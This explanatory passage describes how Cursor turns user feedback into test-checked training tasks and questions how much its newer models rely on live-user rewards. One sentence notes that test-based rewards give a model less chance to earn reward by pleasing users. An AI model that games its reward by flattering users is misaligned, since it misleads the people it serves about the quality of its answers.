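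Later in 2026, Cursor's Lee Robinson described a more indirect use of feedback in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). Cursor uses thumbs ratings, written comments and A/B tests to find where its models are weak, and its engineers then write evaluations and harder training tasks based on what they find. A computer can check the results of many of these tasks. For example, the engineers delete a feature from a working program and reward the model if all the program's tests pass again. Because the reward on such tasks depends on tests rather than users' reactions, the model has less opportunity to earn it by pleasing users. The approach is harder to apply to personal advice or conversation, where no test can confirm that an answer was good.

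It is unclear how much Cursor's newest models depend on rewards from live users. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, about a model released jointly with SpaceXAI, describes training on model-generated data, engineering data and a wide range of set tasks, but does not mention such rewards.
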